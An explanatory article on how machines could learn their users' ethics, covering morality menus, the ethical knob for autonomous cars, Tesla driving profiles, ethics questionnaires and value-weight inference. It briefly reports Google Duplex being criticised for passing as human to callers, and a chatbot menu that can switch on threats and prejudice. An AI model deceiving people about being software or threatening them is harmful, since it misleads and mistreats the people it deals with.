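# How a machine could learn its user's ethics: questionnaires, interviews and demonstration by a reference person

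## Moral settings and the alternatives to them

Household robots, care robots, voice assistants and autonomous cars act on behalf of their users, and some of what they do is morally significant. People disagree about moral questions, so someone has to decide whose view the machine follows. A manufacturer can fix one answer for every customer. Alternatively, the machine can follow the moral views of its particular user, who can enter them through settings or let the machine learn them from a questionnaire, an interview or the user's own conduct. The field that studies these questions is called machine ethics.

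*LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that would stop for a ladybird in its path, where an ordinary one would suck it up. The robot checks whether anything lies ahead, then whether it is an animal, and then how big it is, since the nozzle endangers a ladybird but not a cat. To recognise a ladybird, it would combine a colour sensor, software that measures the spots on the wings, and image recognition of the whole animal, because other things, such as a piece of pizza, can also be red and spotted. Three students built a small version in 2017. It recognised ladybirds, or objects much like them, and stopped work when they were present, as Bendel reported in *Das LADYBIRD-Projekt* (2019).

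The engineering is manageable, but satisfying every owner is harder because people disagree about which animals a robot vacuum cleaner should spare. Many people like ladybirds, and some countries consider them lucky. Other people vacuum precisely because there is a spider or a woodlouse on the floor, and at one event a woman in Bendel's audience described ladybirds as little monsters that fall upon the world and destroy it. Any fixed rule will therefore be wrong for some households.

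Critics sometimes argue that machine ethics must fail because moral machines would need a global ethics, which nobody has. Bendel replies that in the house and garden the individual morality of the residents is often all that counts. The robot does what its owner would do, and people who want a different robot buy a different one, much as they do with organic food. This seems right for vacuum cleaners, largely because nobody outside the household is harmed, apart from insects such as ladybirds. The argument is harder to make for a car.

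Hard ethics is what law and binding norms require of everyone. For example, a car must stop at a red light, whoever owns it. Soft ethics covers the moral choices left to the individual within those limits, such as whether to spare a beetle. Fitting a machine to its user makes sense only for soft ethics, but some users want it for hard ethics too. In WardsAuto, a team at the chip maker Intel reported that potential passengers very often want an autonomous car that drives the way they do, including following or breaking traffic laws as they would.

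### The morality menu

A moral setting is an option that lets a user tell a machine directly how to behave in a morally relevant matter. For the vacuum cleaner, Bendel considered a "kill button" tied to particular animals, or a menu that would let the owner adjust the robot's morality. The menu developed into a general concept, the morality menu, which is a list of behavioural rules on a display, each with a slider that switches the rule on or off. It is meant to transfer one person's morality to a machine.

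Bendel drew up two designs, one for LADYBIRD and one for a voicebot that telephones on its owner's behalf to make reservations and place orders. He modelled the voicebot on Google Duplex, which imitated human speech down to the "ums" between thoughts. Critics accused Duplex of lying, and according to The Decoder, Google responded by having it identify itself as software at the start of a call. Google made that decision for all users, whereas a morality menu could leave it to each owner. The person called, however, has the most at stake and would have no control over the setting.

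The first morality menu to be implemented was for a chatbot, MOBO. Three students at Bendel's school, Ozan Firat, Levin Padayatty and Yusuf Or, worked on it from June 2019 to January 2020. *The Birth of the Morality Menu*, a short account of the project, describes how the user enters some personal information and then switches nine rules of conduct on or off. The sliders control whether MOBO pays compliments, answers with prejudice, threatens the person it is talking to, and uses the formal or informal form of address. The list is odd because it puts formal address, a matter of manners, alongside prejudice and threats, which most people would want to be unavailable altogether. The menu copies whatever morality the user enters, even a nasty one, so any limits have to come from the designer's choice of rules.

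In 2022 Marc Heimann, supervised by Bendel, applied the idea to Lio, a care robot from the Swiss company F&P Robotics. The result, CARE-MOMO, is a morality module that contains a morality menu. Care recipients use sliders on a display to determine how they want to be treated (Bendel and Heimann 2022, *The CARE-MOMO Project*). The sliders fall into three categories, and each slider turns a function on or off. The module is a prototype that F&P can adopt in whole or in part. *A CARE-MOMO for Lio* justifies it by the patient's personal autonomy and well-being. The case for a setting is especially strong here, since the patient who sets the robot is also the person it will handle. But some patients need a care robot because they are ill or confused, and they may struggle with a screen of sliders.

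Each of these menus belongs to a single device, so a person with a vacuum cleaner, a chatbot and a car would have to start again with each. The morality markup language, MOML, is a step towards portable settings. It uses XML, a text format in which tags label each piece of information so that different programs can read it. Simon Giller developed it in a bachelor thesis. In a summary, Giller calls the variation in people's moral concepts the biggest obstacle and presents the morality menu as the answer, with the language recording the rules a person has chosen rather than prescribing a morality. Giller produced an XML schema, a formal description of what a valid document looks like, and tried it in a test scenario. Anyone can write a MOML document and check it against the schema, but the check covers only form. Giller left to future work a controlled vocabulary that would define the terms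 and commands. Without one, two machines could read the same valid document and do different things.

A MOML document is a simple ethical profile, a stored model of one person's moral preferences that a machine can consult when it makes a choice. Profiles can be much richer than a list of switches, and they don't have to come from a menu.

### The ethical knob

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) applied moral settings to autonomous cars. The passenger sets a dial in advance to control what the car does in accidents where someone will be harmed whatever it does. In its simplest form, the dial has three positions. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its own passengers to save other people. In egoistic mode, it always sacrifices other people to save its passengers. In impartial mode, it gives every life equal weight and minimises deaths, using a default or a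 random draw to break ties.

If the car must choose between one passenger and several pedestrians, the passenger survives only in egoistic mode. If it must choose between several pedestrians and one passer-by, with the passenger safe either way, the knob makes no difference and the car takes the path with fewer deaths.

One reason to let passengers make this choice is that people may refuse to get into a car that is legally required to be impartial, while carmakers left to themselves would sell cars that favour the buyer. Contissa and colleagues develop a legal argument most fully. A human driver who stays on course and kills several pedestrians to save his own life may escape punishment through the defence of necessity, which can excuse someone who does harm to get out of a grave danger that he did not cause. A programmer who writes the same behaviour into a car is in no danger, so the defence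 does not fit. The knob returns the choice to someone whose life is at stake. That person might still owe damages, and would presumably pay a higher insurance premium for an egoistic setting.

The outcomes of real accidents are seldom certain, so the more interesting version of the knob is continuous. It gives the passenger's life a weight of *x* and a third party's life a weight of 1 − *x*. If swerving would kill the passenger with probability *p*, and holding course would kill the third party with probability *q*, the car swerves when *x* × *p* is less than (1 − *x*) × *q* and holds course when it is greater.

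In the worked example a passenger sets the knob at 0.6, and so values his own life one and a half times as much as a stranger's. Swerving carries a 0.5 chance of killing him, holding course a 0.9 chance of killing the stranger. The products are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for holding course, and the car swerves. Lower the stranger's risk to 0.7 and the second product falls to 0.28, so the car drives straight on. At an impartial setting of 0.5 it would still have swerved. (A little algebra turns this into a rule of thumb: the car swerves when *q*/*p*, the ratio of the two risks, is greater than *x*/(1 − *x*), the ratio of the two weights.)

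When several people are at risk, the car multiplies each group's figure by the number of people in it. With four passengers and two strangers, the passengers' figure rises from 0.30 to 1.2 and the strangers' from 0.36 to 0.72, so the car holds course instead of swerving.

At the far end of the dial things become ugly. A passenger who sets 0.95 values his life nineteen times as much as a pedestrian's. Suppose going straight is certain to kill the pedestrian and swerving carries a 10% chance of killing the passenger. The car goes straight. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept this, and they leave it to each legal system to set a threshold for acceptable selfishness. If the knob can turn past that threshold, the manufacturer is liable as well as the passenger. In the terms used above, hard ethics puts a stop on the dial, and soft ethics is the part of the dial that still turns.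 (Some writers would weld it in one position for everyone.)

A single number also doesn't capture how a user would add up harms. Suppose that driving on would kill one pedestrian with probability 0.9, while swerving would kill each of three passers-by with probability 0.6. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1.8, so by that measure the car should drive on. A rule inspired by the philosopher John Rawls instead compares the risk to whoever fares worst under each option. That risk is 0.9 if the car drives on and 0.6 if it swerves, so the car should swerve. Contissa and colleagues find the second answer counterintuitive, because someone who did not know which of the four people they would turn out to be would face a 0.45 chance of death under it and only 0.225 under the first. They may well be right, but people disagree about how to add up harms, and the designer of a knob that lets users weigh only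 passengers against strangers has already made that choice for them.

Three years later, two of the three, with other colleagues, asked whether the car could set the knob itself. *A genetic approach to the ethical knob* (Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues, 2020) uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and breeds the next generation from the better ones. The candidates were neural networks that had to find a value for the knob. They learned from simulated collisions, aiming for a trade-off between the passengers' ethical preferences and social values. This saves the passenger from having to pick a number, but it does less to explain the harder part of the problem, which is how the car would find out what the passenger's ethical preferences are.

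### Driving profiles on sale

Moral choices arise in ordinary driving as well as in unavoidable crashes. Himmelreich (2020), in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, starts from the unprotected left turn, in which a driver turns across oncoming traffic. The risk of any single turn is negligible, but across a large fleet of self-driving cars the small risks add up to a significant number of expected injuries. Developers therefore already face the question of whether the cars should make such turns at all. A passenger might reasonably want a say in it, since avoiding these turns means a longer route but reduces a small danger, some of it to strangers.

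Carmakers now sell settings of this sort for everyday driving, though they don't call them moral. Tesla's driver-assistance system is the best-known example. It steers, brakes and changes lanes by itself, but TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) classes it as Level 2, which means the driver is always responsible. Tesla still calls the system Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States. In Europe, Tesla renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving after Germany called the old name misleading, as Lambert reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026).

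*Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, defines five speed profiles for the driver to choose from. Sloth drives under the speed limit and is the default. Chill keeps to slower lanes and makes few lane changes. Standard goes at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic. Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max is faster still. The driver's choice is in effect an ethical profile with a single entry, and the car stores it with the driver's other preferences, so two people who share a car can each have their own.

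The driver chooses driving style and top speed together. Until late 2025 the scroll wheel set a precise maximum speed. According to Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, a copy of Tesla's release notes, the wheel now switches between profiles, and more assertive profiles have higher top speeds. Many owners objected because they wanted to set the speed themselves and have the profile control only style. In August 2026 Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, called a separate speed control an "anti pattern" and more or less confirmed that it would not return, according to IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The controls seem to differ by country. The blogger 王工拆车 (2026), in *特斯拉辅助驾驶FSD推送，五种驾驶风格随心切换*, shows drivers in China with five styles and a wheel that fine-tunes the maximum speed, and one edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* still lists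 a speed offset among the optional settings.

These profiles also extend into hard ethics. An earlier set had three modes, Chill, Average and Assertive, and InsideEVs noted that the last two let the car roll through stop signs without halting, which is illegal. With the current profiles the issue is speeding, and the owner pays any fine.

### Where settings fail

A setting covers only what somebody foresaw, because the designer has to think of a situation in order to list it. The user then has to picture what each choice will lead to. If the LADYBIRD menu were sold with a switch marked "spare ladybirds", an owner might turn it on thinking of one beetle on a carpet, and then one autumn ladybirds might come in by the hundred. Or a pet lizard might escape from its terrarium and lie injured under the sofa, and no switch would apply to it. Bendel mentions both cases, but an owner reading the menu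 would probably not think of either.

That second task is hard even with a complete list, because few people would be able to work out which number matches their feeling or what a given number would make the car do. Someone who turns the ethical knob to 0.95 may only mean that they want to get home alive. By the formula above, the car would then kill a pedestrian with certainty to spare its passenger any risk of death greater than about 5%.

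Tesla's profiles look far simpler, but owners also have trouble predicting them because their behaviour changes between software updates. IT之家 reported complaints that Standard was too fast, and others that Mad Max sometimes drove below the speed limit. Tesla makes every owner watch a tutorial and pass a short quiz before first use, but the quiz can't prepare them for how a profile such as Hurry will behave after the next update.

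The number of settings is another problem, because more settings describe a person better but also require more work from them. MOBO's nine rules already allow 512 combinations for a chatbot, where the worst risk is rudeness, and a car would need many more. Tesla instead reduced driving style to five options, so a driver who likes brisk lane changes but wants to stay under the speed limit has no profile to pick.

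People may also be poor judges of themselves. In three online surveys from June 2015, which Contissa and colleagues recount, participants approved of cars that minimise the number of deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. Both answers are sincere, the first given as a citizen and the second as a passenger, but a knob can record only one of them. A more mundane example comes from Tesla owners, some of whom say they often have to take over because the car's speed is not what they expected. These complaints don't show how common the problem is, and the profiles are partly to blame. But a driver who picks a setting and then keeps overriding it has given the car conflicting evidence of what they want.

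### Testing, interviewing, observing

If users can't reliably describe their own ethics on a control panel, the machine or its builder has to learn them another way. The three main candidates are questionnaires, interviews and demonstration by a reference person, which differ in their inputs and outputs.

A test asks the user fixed questions. The user might rate statements about animals or face a scenario choice, a question that describes a situation and asks for one of several actions. For example, if the robot has ten minutes of battery left and there is a ladybird in the dirtiest corner, should it clean or wait? The test converts the answers into numbers. These may be used to assign the user to a group of like-minded people, or they may be value weights, which measure how much one consideration counts for that user against others. The user no longer has to set *x* directly, because the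 test calculates it from many small answers. However, someone else still writes the questions, and the situations are still imaginary.

An interview lets the user describe her values in her own words. The owner explains that she doesn't mind killing moths, which eat her jumpers, but hates to kill anything useful or harmless. Because she gives a reason, her answer covers more cases than a switch would, including bees, which nobody asked her about. The interview produces a description of her values, in text or a more structured form, which a machine then has to use to decide what to do about the particular insect in front of it.

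A machine can learn by observing its owner's conduct. If she carries ladybirds to the window and vacuums up spiders, the machine learns from a record of this behaviour without asking her anything. Such a record is called a demonstration, and the reference person is the person whose conduct or judgement the machine is to reproduce, usually but not always the user. Imitation learning trains the machine to output the action that the demonstrator took in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals that would explain the behaviour, and the machine then acts on those goals. The software researcher Dirk Riehle, who wants a car to decide in an emergency as its driver would, contrasts a person answering a questionnaire in an armchair with a driver in action.

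Tesla appears to be moving in this direction. In July 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a customer whose car kept leaving the carpool lane at the wrong moment. IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉FSD将记住驾驶员操作习惯，实现个性化自动驾驶* (2026) reports him as saying that the cars would begin to remember each driver's specific interventions and adjust to individual preferences. Tesla already had a setting for that lane, with the options Auto, Yes and No, but it evidently had not been enough. Interventions are ambiguous, however, because a driver who grabs the wheel may dislike the lane or the speed, or may just have remembered an errand. Tesla has also added a menu that appears after every takeover so that the driver can give a reason.

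## Questionnaires that sort users into ethical profiles

In most psychological tests of ethics, the user rates how much they agree or disagree with a series of statements, called items. Averaging the answers to items about the same trait, such as concern about harm, gives a score for that trait, and the scores determine the user's ethical profile. The designer decides in advance what the machine should do by default for each profile. When a moral choice comes up, the machine looks up its user's profile and follows the default.

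Exosoul, a project at the University of L'Aquila in Italy, follows this plan closely. The researchers want to build a "software exoskeleton", a program that deals with websites, apps and other automated systems on a person's behalf and respects that person's moral preferences. In *Exosoul* (2022), Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues describe how a new user would fill in a questionnaire and receive one of a few default profiles. When an ethical question comes up on a website, the program would consult the profile and propose an answer for the user to confirm.

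Sorting users into profiles works only if the scores are accurate enough to separate people and those in the same group want a machine to do roughly the same things. Psychologists have spent decades studying the accuracy of scores, but they have much less evidence on whether people with similar scores want the same behaviour from a machine.

### What the tests measure

Exosoul started from the Ethics Position Questionnaire (EPQ), which the psychologist Donelson Forsyth published in 1980. It measures idealism, here meaning the conviction that one must not harm others, and relativism, here meaning doubt that any moral rule holds everywhere.

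UC San Diego's *Ethics Position Questionnaire (EPQ)* reproduces the original version, which has ten items for each trait, answered on a scale from 1 to 9 with 5 as neutral. In *Individual differences in ethics positions*, O'Boyle and Forsyth (2021) cut this to five items per trait to make the EPQ-5. They dropped some statements that were off-topic, including one about "perfect action" that didn't mention harm, and others that were too wordy.

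A person can be high or low on each trait, which gives four types:

| | Low relativism | High relativism |
|---|---|---|
| **High idealism** | Absolutist: avoids harm and trusts universal rules | Situationist: avoids harm but judges case by case |
| **Low idealism** | Exceptionist: trusts rules but accepts exceptions when the benefit outweighs the harm | Subjectivist: accepts neither universal rules nor a ban on harm |

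To assign the types, researchers usually split each scale at the median, the score that half the sample exceeds. O'Boyle and Forsyth acknowledge that statisticians advise against splitting a continuous score in two, but they defend the practice with the results of a clustering algorithm, which looks for natural groups in the data. It found four groups, which matched the median split for 89% of 8,692 respondents. This match is weaker evidence for four types than it seems, because the algorithm used the same two scores as the median split. Those scores are almost uncorrelated, so the respondents form a fairly even cloud that the algorithm would probably divide into quarters even if people didn't fall into four distinct types.

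The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, gives a person separate scores for concern about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world* (Donati, Gozzano and colleagues, 2026) describes the questionnaire's two parts. In one, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are to deciding whether something is moral. In the other, they agree or disagree with moral statements, for example that people should be loyal to relatives who have done wrong.

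O'Boyle and Forsyth compared this questionnaire with the EPQ-5 in 8,635 people. Idealists cared more about harm (a correlation of 0.53) and fairness (0.38), while relativists cared less about sanctity (−0.33). Loyalty and authority correlated only weakly with either trait. A machine that had only its user's EPQ scores would therefore miss most of what that user thinks about family or obedience.

Other tests measure how far a user agrees with utilitarians, who judge an act by its results, and with deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results. This distinction is closer to the choice a car might face. The Consequentialist Scale, which Jeffrey Robinson published in 2012, has five items for each side, including "Some rules should never be broken". The Ethical Standards of Judgment Questionnaire (ESJQ) measures the same two views with twelve different items.

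*German validation of three ethics questionnaires* (Teichmann, Melchior and Kosteletos, 2025) tested German versions of the EPQ-5, the Consequentialist Scale and the ESJQ on 263 people, 102 of whom answered again four weeks later. The table compares the results with earlier ones. Cronbach's alpha measures how strongly the answers to the items on one scale correlate, and researchers usually want it between 0.70 and 0.90. Test-retest reliability measures how closely people's results agree when they take the same test twice.

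| Scale | Alpha, earlier studies | Alpha, German | Test-retest, four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPQ-5: idealism | 0.80 and 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.856 |
| EPQ-5: relativism | 0.70 and 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.805 |
| Consequentialist Scale: deontology | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.871 |
| Consequentialist Scale: utilitarianism | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.796 |
| ESJQ: formalism (judging by rules) | 0.70 to 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.861 |
| ESJQ: consequentialism | 0.70 to 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.758 |

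Longer scales tend to be more internally consistent. In *The effects of idealism and relativism on the moral judgement*, the full ten-item scales had alphas of 0.93 for idealism and 0.88 for relativism.

The German ESJQ did badly. Both it and the Consequentialist Scale have a scale for judging by consequences, but when the same people took both tests, the correlation between their scores on those scales was −0.03. A manufacturer that picked one test over the other would have ended up with an unrelated profile of the same customer.

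### Measurement error

Suppose the owner of a care robot takes the 20-item EPQ and scores 7.2 on idealism and 4.1 on relativism. With the dividing line at the midpoint of 5, she is an absolutist. But if she took the test on many different days without changing her views, her scores would still scatter a little. The standard error of measurement is the typical size of that scatter:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

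If scores across all users have a standard deviation of 1.2 and the test has a reliability of 0.80, the standard error is 1.2 × √0.20, or about 0.54. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way. Her idealism lies between about 6.1 and 8.3, entirely above the line. Her relativism lies between about 3.0 and 5.2, so she might instead be a situationist who wants the robot to judge case by case.

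The chance of that is only about 5%. A neighbour who scored 4.6 on relativism would have a nearly one in four chance of being on the wrong side, and many people score near the middle of this scale.

Real tests may be a bit less reliable than the one in the example. The test-retest figures in the table apply to the average of two sittings, and a machine would normally get only one. For a single sitting, they come to about 0.75 for idealism and 0.67 for relativism. (The confidence interval that Teichmann and colleagues print for relativism, 0.772 to 0.902, fits a value of 0.850 better than 0.805, so 0.805 may be a misprint. If it is, the single-sitting figure is 0.74.) With a reliability of 0.70, the owner's interval for relativism widens to between 2.8 and 5.4.

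The dividing line between types also varies by sample. The median for idealism was 3.6 on a five-point scale in the large, mostly American sample of O'Boyle and Forsyth, and 4.0 in the German sample, so someone who scores 3.8 would count as an idealist in the first but not in the second. Teichmann and colleagues could assign a type to only 194 of their 263 respondents, because the rest had a score exactly on a median. A machine would do better to store the scores with their margins of error instead of types. It could then ask a few more questions whenever a close score mattered.

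### The Exosoul experiment

Alfieri and colleagues analysed responses from 317 university students with an average age of 20.5, after removing 13 outliers. The online questionnaire took about 15 minutes and measured seven traits: idealism, relativism, honesty/humility (dealing fairly with others even when one could exploit them), conscientiousness, Machiavellianism, narcissism, and normativism (the view that values come from external norms and ideals). Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items on a scale, ranged from 0.63 to 0.81. The students also reported how often they did certain things online, such as using a friend's photo without permission, running software without a licence, or reading a website's privacy policy.

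The researchers then looked for groups of students with similar scores on the seven traits. They first merged the most similar students step by step, which suggested two groups. They then used k-means, in which the researcher chooses the number of groups and an algorithm reassigns people until each is in the group whose average scores are closest to their own. The 210 students the researchers called "virtuous" scored higher on idealism, honesty/humility and conscientiousness. The other 107, the "opportunists", scored higher on relativism, Machiavellianism and narcissism. The groups did not differ in normativism.

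A statistical check put about 98% of the students in the correct group, but it used the same seven scores that had defined the groups, so it doesn't show how well the groups predict behaviour. The virtuous students reported fewer privacy violations, less copyright infringement and a little more caution, but the published statistics imply that group membership accounts for only about 8% of the variation in privacy violation, 9% in copyright infringement and 2% in caution. If one opportunist and one virtuous student were picked at random, the opportunist would report more privacy violation roughly two times in three, compared with one in two by chance.

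Even these figures may be too high, because the students reported their own behaviour in the same sitting. Someone who wants to look good will deny both manipulating people and pirating software, so the two answers will agree regardless of what that person really does.

Alfieri and colleagues also tried four groups, to match the four types of the EPQ, and named them legalist, sensible, virtuous and opportunist. Only the opportunists differed from the others in privacy violation, and the four groups together explained about 7% of the variation, slightly less than the two groups had.

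A year later, Alfieri, Donati and colleagues (2023) changed the project's approach in *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World*, mainly because of what they called the "poor predictive powers" of the first questionnaire. They concluded that labels such as "idealistic" or "Machiavellian" were neither necessary nor sufficient to determine how someone would act in specific circumstances. They also felt that applying such labels meant passing judgement on users.

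Their new questionnaire has thirteen short scenarios. In one, the machine that manages the queue at a post office breaks down, and a clerk starts writing out numbers by hand. Would the user stop and help? After answering yes or no, the user rates from 1 to 5 how much each of four things weighed in the choice: consequences for others, consequences for the user, personal experience and respect for the law. (Researchers can also infer such value weights from the choices alone, without asking for them.)

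Of 122 participants, 88 finished, in 26 minutes on average. Some answers came out as the designers had hoped. For example, the 14 people who would not warn an acquaintance about a damaging lie gave consequences for themselves an average weight of 4.36. But they gave personal experience 4.43, and that rating was high in nearly every scenario, so it hardly distinguished one choice from another. The researchers plan to split that rating in two. In some scenarios, almost everyone gave the same answer. For instance, 83 of the 88 would not raise their own exam grades online, even if they were fairly sure of getting away with it. Alfieri and colleagues found the results encouraging and began a larger survey, but this trial did not test whether the new answers predict behaviour better than the old ones.

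### Answers as dispositions

A machine also needs to know what an answer about an imaginary post office implies for other situations. Donati, Assadi and colleagues (2024), in *On Representing Humans’ Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions*, treat such an answer as evidence of a disposition, a tendency that shows when something triggers it. A person can be helpful even when nobody needs help, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. On this account, an ethical profile is a set of rules about what the person tends to do in each kind of situation.

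The program should record an answer only if it is consistent with the reasons the user gives for it. In one scenario, the gate of a private park is open, nobody is around, and there is ripe fruit on the trees. If a user would steal some fruit but says that respect for the law weighed heavily in the decision, the answer makes no sense and the program should record nothing. If the user would steal some and says the law weighed little, the program should record that the user is "law defying". As of 2024, Donati and colleagues had specified this filter, which they called an oracle, but had not built it.

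The 2026 paper gives a formula for checking how well a user's reasons match an action. The designer rates each action from 1 to 5 on four scales: consequences for others, consequences for oneself, compliance with social norms, and fit with personal experience. In the paper's example, taking the fruit is (1, 4, 1, 3) and leaving it is (5, 2, 5, 4). A user who would take the fruit rates her reasons on the same scales, say (1, 5, 1, 5). The program compares the two sets of ratings scale by scale and divides the sum of the smaller numbers by the sum of the larger ones. Here that gives (1 + 4 + 1 + 3) / (1 + 5 + 1 + 5) = 9/12 = 0.75. With the threshold at 0.7, the match is close enough for the program to store the disposition.

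A user who would pick the fruit to share it with her neighbours before it rots might rate her reasons (5, 2, 2, 4). The same calculation gives 7/15, or 0.47, and the program discards her answer as inconsistent. There is nothing wrong with her reasons, but the designer had different ones in mind. Donati and colleagues do allow descriptions of actions to vary from user to user, but then somebody has to find out what each user's descriptions are.

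The stored dispositions are meant for situations the user has never considered. For example, a digital assistant that holds a place in a queue for its user might have to decide whether to swap places with someone in a wheelchair. It looks for a stored disposition with a similar setting and similar options, then picks the action closest to the one the user chose there. It could measure how similar two settings are by counting the features on which they differ, such as "private property" or "no one observing".

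A moral choice can depend on a feature that isn't on the list. Donati and colleagues point out that a person who had refused to take any fruit might change their mind if some of it already lay rotting on the ground. Their model assumes that people are mostly consistent across similar situations. The paper contains no new data, so nobody yet knows how often the assistant would make the same choice as its user.

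### Asking for the user's theory

A more ambitious questionnaire would try to identify the whole ethical theory a user lives by. Designers of moral machines have often used just one theory. For instance, *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos) proposed a utilitarian household robot that aims to maximise human well-being. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) objects that a machine with a single theory will act against everyone who holds a different one.

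Their alternative is Genet, short for General Ethical Theory, a format for storing any of several theories. Like the morality markup language, it uses XML. A Genet file records whether the theory judges acts by their consequences, which beings matter morally (humans, other animals, nature, other sentient beings), and what its principles are.

Most people have never picked an ethical theory, so Rautenbach and Keet suggest a tool that would ask them questions to work out which one they follow. They have not built it, but they give an example with four candidates: utilitarianism, egoism, Kantianism and Christian divine command theory. A user who cares more about intentions than consequences is neither a utilitarian nor an egoist. If she also doesn't believe in God, only Kantianism is left.

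Two questions provide little evidence for a choice that can have serious consequences. In one of the paper's cases, Mia, an alcoholic with an injury, gets very drunk and tells her care robot to bring her more alcohol. The robot refuses if her profile is egoist, because another drink would harm her, but serves her if it is Kantian, because refusing would deny her autonomy. Many Kantians would dispute this reading of Kant. One misunderstood question could therefore decide whether Mia gets the drink. Many people also probably care about intentions in some cases and consequences in others, so no profile would fit them.

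### From a trait to an act

Even with a perfectly accurate score, a designer needs more information to decide how a machine should act. No formula converts 7.2 on idealism into a position on the ethical knob. The score also doesn't determine what a robot vacuum cleaner should do about a ladybird, since the idealism items concern harm to "others" and don't specify whether insects are included. Traits describe how people tend to behave over many occasions, but a machine has to act correctly in a particular situation. Donati and colleagues give the example of a kind person who turns cold under stress at work. In one laboratory study, 36% of subjects cheated when the experimenter left them alone with the answer key, and neither idealism nor relativism was systematically related to cheating.

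Respondents may also choose answers that make them look good. Few people like to disagree with a statement against harming the innocent, and 11.4% of the German respondents got the highest possible score on idealism. They may have been sincere, but their scores don't distinguish them from one another. Wording can also affect answers. In the Exosoul scenario about the park, 86% said they would not go in and "steal" some fruit. Donati and colleagues later changed this to "grab one" and conceded that some of the original wording was biased. They collected no answers to the new version, but more people might well say yes to it.

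Questions can also mean different things in different places. Forsyth, O'Boyle and McDaniel combined 139 samples, totaling 30,230 respondents from 29 countries, and found that levels of idealism and relativism vary by region. Kour gave the EPQ to 274 bank managers in Punjab, India. Most were situationists, and none were exceptionists or subjectivists.

The managers' ethics may really be that uniform, or the managers may tend to agree with whatever is on the form. Agreeing with an EPQ item always raises a score, so people with that tendency score high on both traits and are classed as situationists. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to check that the items work the same way in each country. O'Boyle and Forsyth found that the EPQ-5 items work the same way for men and women, but they did not compare countries. Teichmann and colleagues suspect that the items in the German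 ESJQ leave too much room for interpretation or don't carry over well between cultures. A company that sells one robot worldwide with one translated questionnaire would have the same problem, and its customers couldn't detect it.

The designers reply that a profile is only a starting point. The Exosoul team planned from the beginning to refine each default profile with data from its user, and Alfieri and colleagues want the program to keep updating the profile as the two interact. This is a good answer where mistakes do little harm. If the program wrongly proposes to switch off an ad blocker on a small newspaper's website, the user can say no, and the program can learn from the refusal. The answer is weaker for a car about to crash, because there is no time to consult the user.

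The reply also makes the questionnaire less useful. If the groups explain only 8% or 9% of even the behaviour they predict best, the machine has to learn almost everything about its user from later corrections. It might do nearly as well to start everyone on the same average profile and skip the test. Rautenbach and Keet can't make this reply so easily, because they want changes of theory to be difficult and rare. A small change to a stored theory can reverse what the machine does, and they worry about people switching theories to suit the moment, so the first set of answers given to Genet would have to be right.

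## Choices between scenarios that reveal how a user weighs values

In Exosoul's second questionnaire, users rated their own reasons, but a program can also infer a user's value weights from their choices alone. It presents a series of scenarios in which values conflict, then searches for the weights that best explain what the user chose.

### From choices to value weights

Most of this research uses the logistic choice model or a close relative. It gives the probability that a person will pick option A over option B:

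P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(x_A − x_B)))

x_A and x_B describe the two options as lists of numbers, one for each consideration, such as how far the option respects the user's autonomy or protects her health. The list w holds her value weights in the same order. The dot means multiply each weight by the difference between the options on that consideration, then add up the results. exp raises *e*, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. If the total is zero, the options appeal to her equally and the probability is 0.5. The more the total favours A, the closer the probability is to 1.

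Suppose a care robot notices that its user is still in bed at ten. The option "leave me alone" scores 1 for autonomy and 0 for health, and "check on me" scores the reverse. The user weighs autonomy at 1.2 and health at 0.8. The weighted difference between the options is 1.2 × (1 − 0) + 0.8 × (0 − 1) = 0.4, so the model's predicted probability that she chooses to be left alone is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 0.60. The probability that she chooses the check is therefore about 0.40.

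The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio. A second user with weights of 2.4 and 1.6 also values autonomy one and a half times as much as health, but his total is 0.8, and he picks "leave me alone" 69% of the time. The larger the weights, the more decisive the user. Small weights mean that he wavers or clicks without reading. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) warn against a related misreading in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, the young patient isn't necessarily worth nine times as much.

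### Working backwards from the answers

The program has to infer the user's weights from their answers. In the simplest case, it considers only two profiles. An autonomy-first user picks "leave me alone" 80% of the time, and a health-first user picks it 30% of the time. Before the first question, the program gives each profile a probability of one half. It then uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities, multiplying each one by the chance that such a user would give the observed answers and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

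If the user picks "leave me alone" three times in a row, the chance of those answers is 0.8³ = 0.512 for an autonomy-first user and 0.3³ = 0.027 for a health-first one. The probability that she is autonomy-first is then 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.027), or 95%. If she picks it only two times out of three, the chances are 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063, and the probability that she is autonomy-first falls to 67%.

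The calculation treats the answers as independent. If the robot asked the same question three times in five minutes, the user would probably repeat herself, and her three answers would provide little more evidence than one. The result also depends on the starting odds. If the manufacturer knew that 80% of its customers were health-first, the same three picks would give only an 83% probability that she is autonomy-first. Real programs consider a continuous range of weights instead of two profiles, but they use the same logic.

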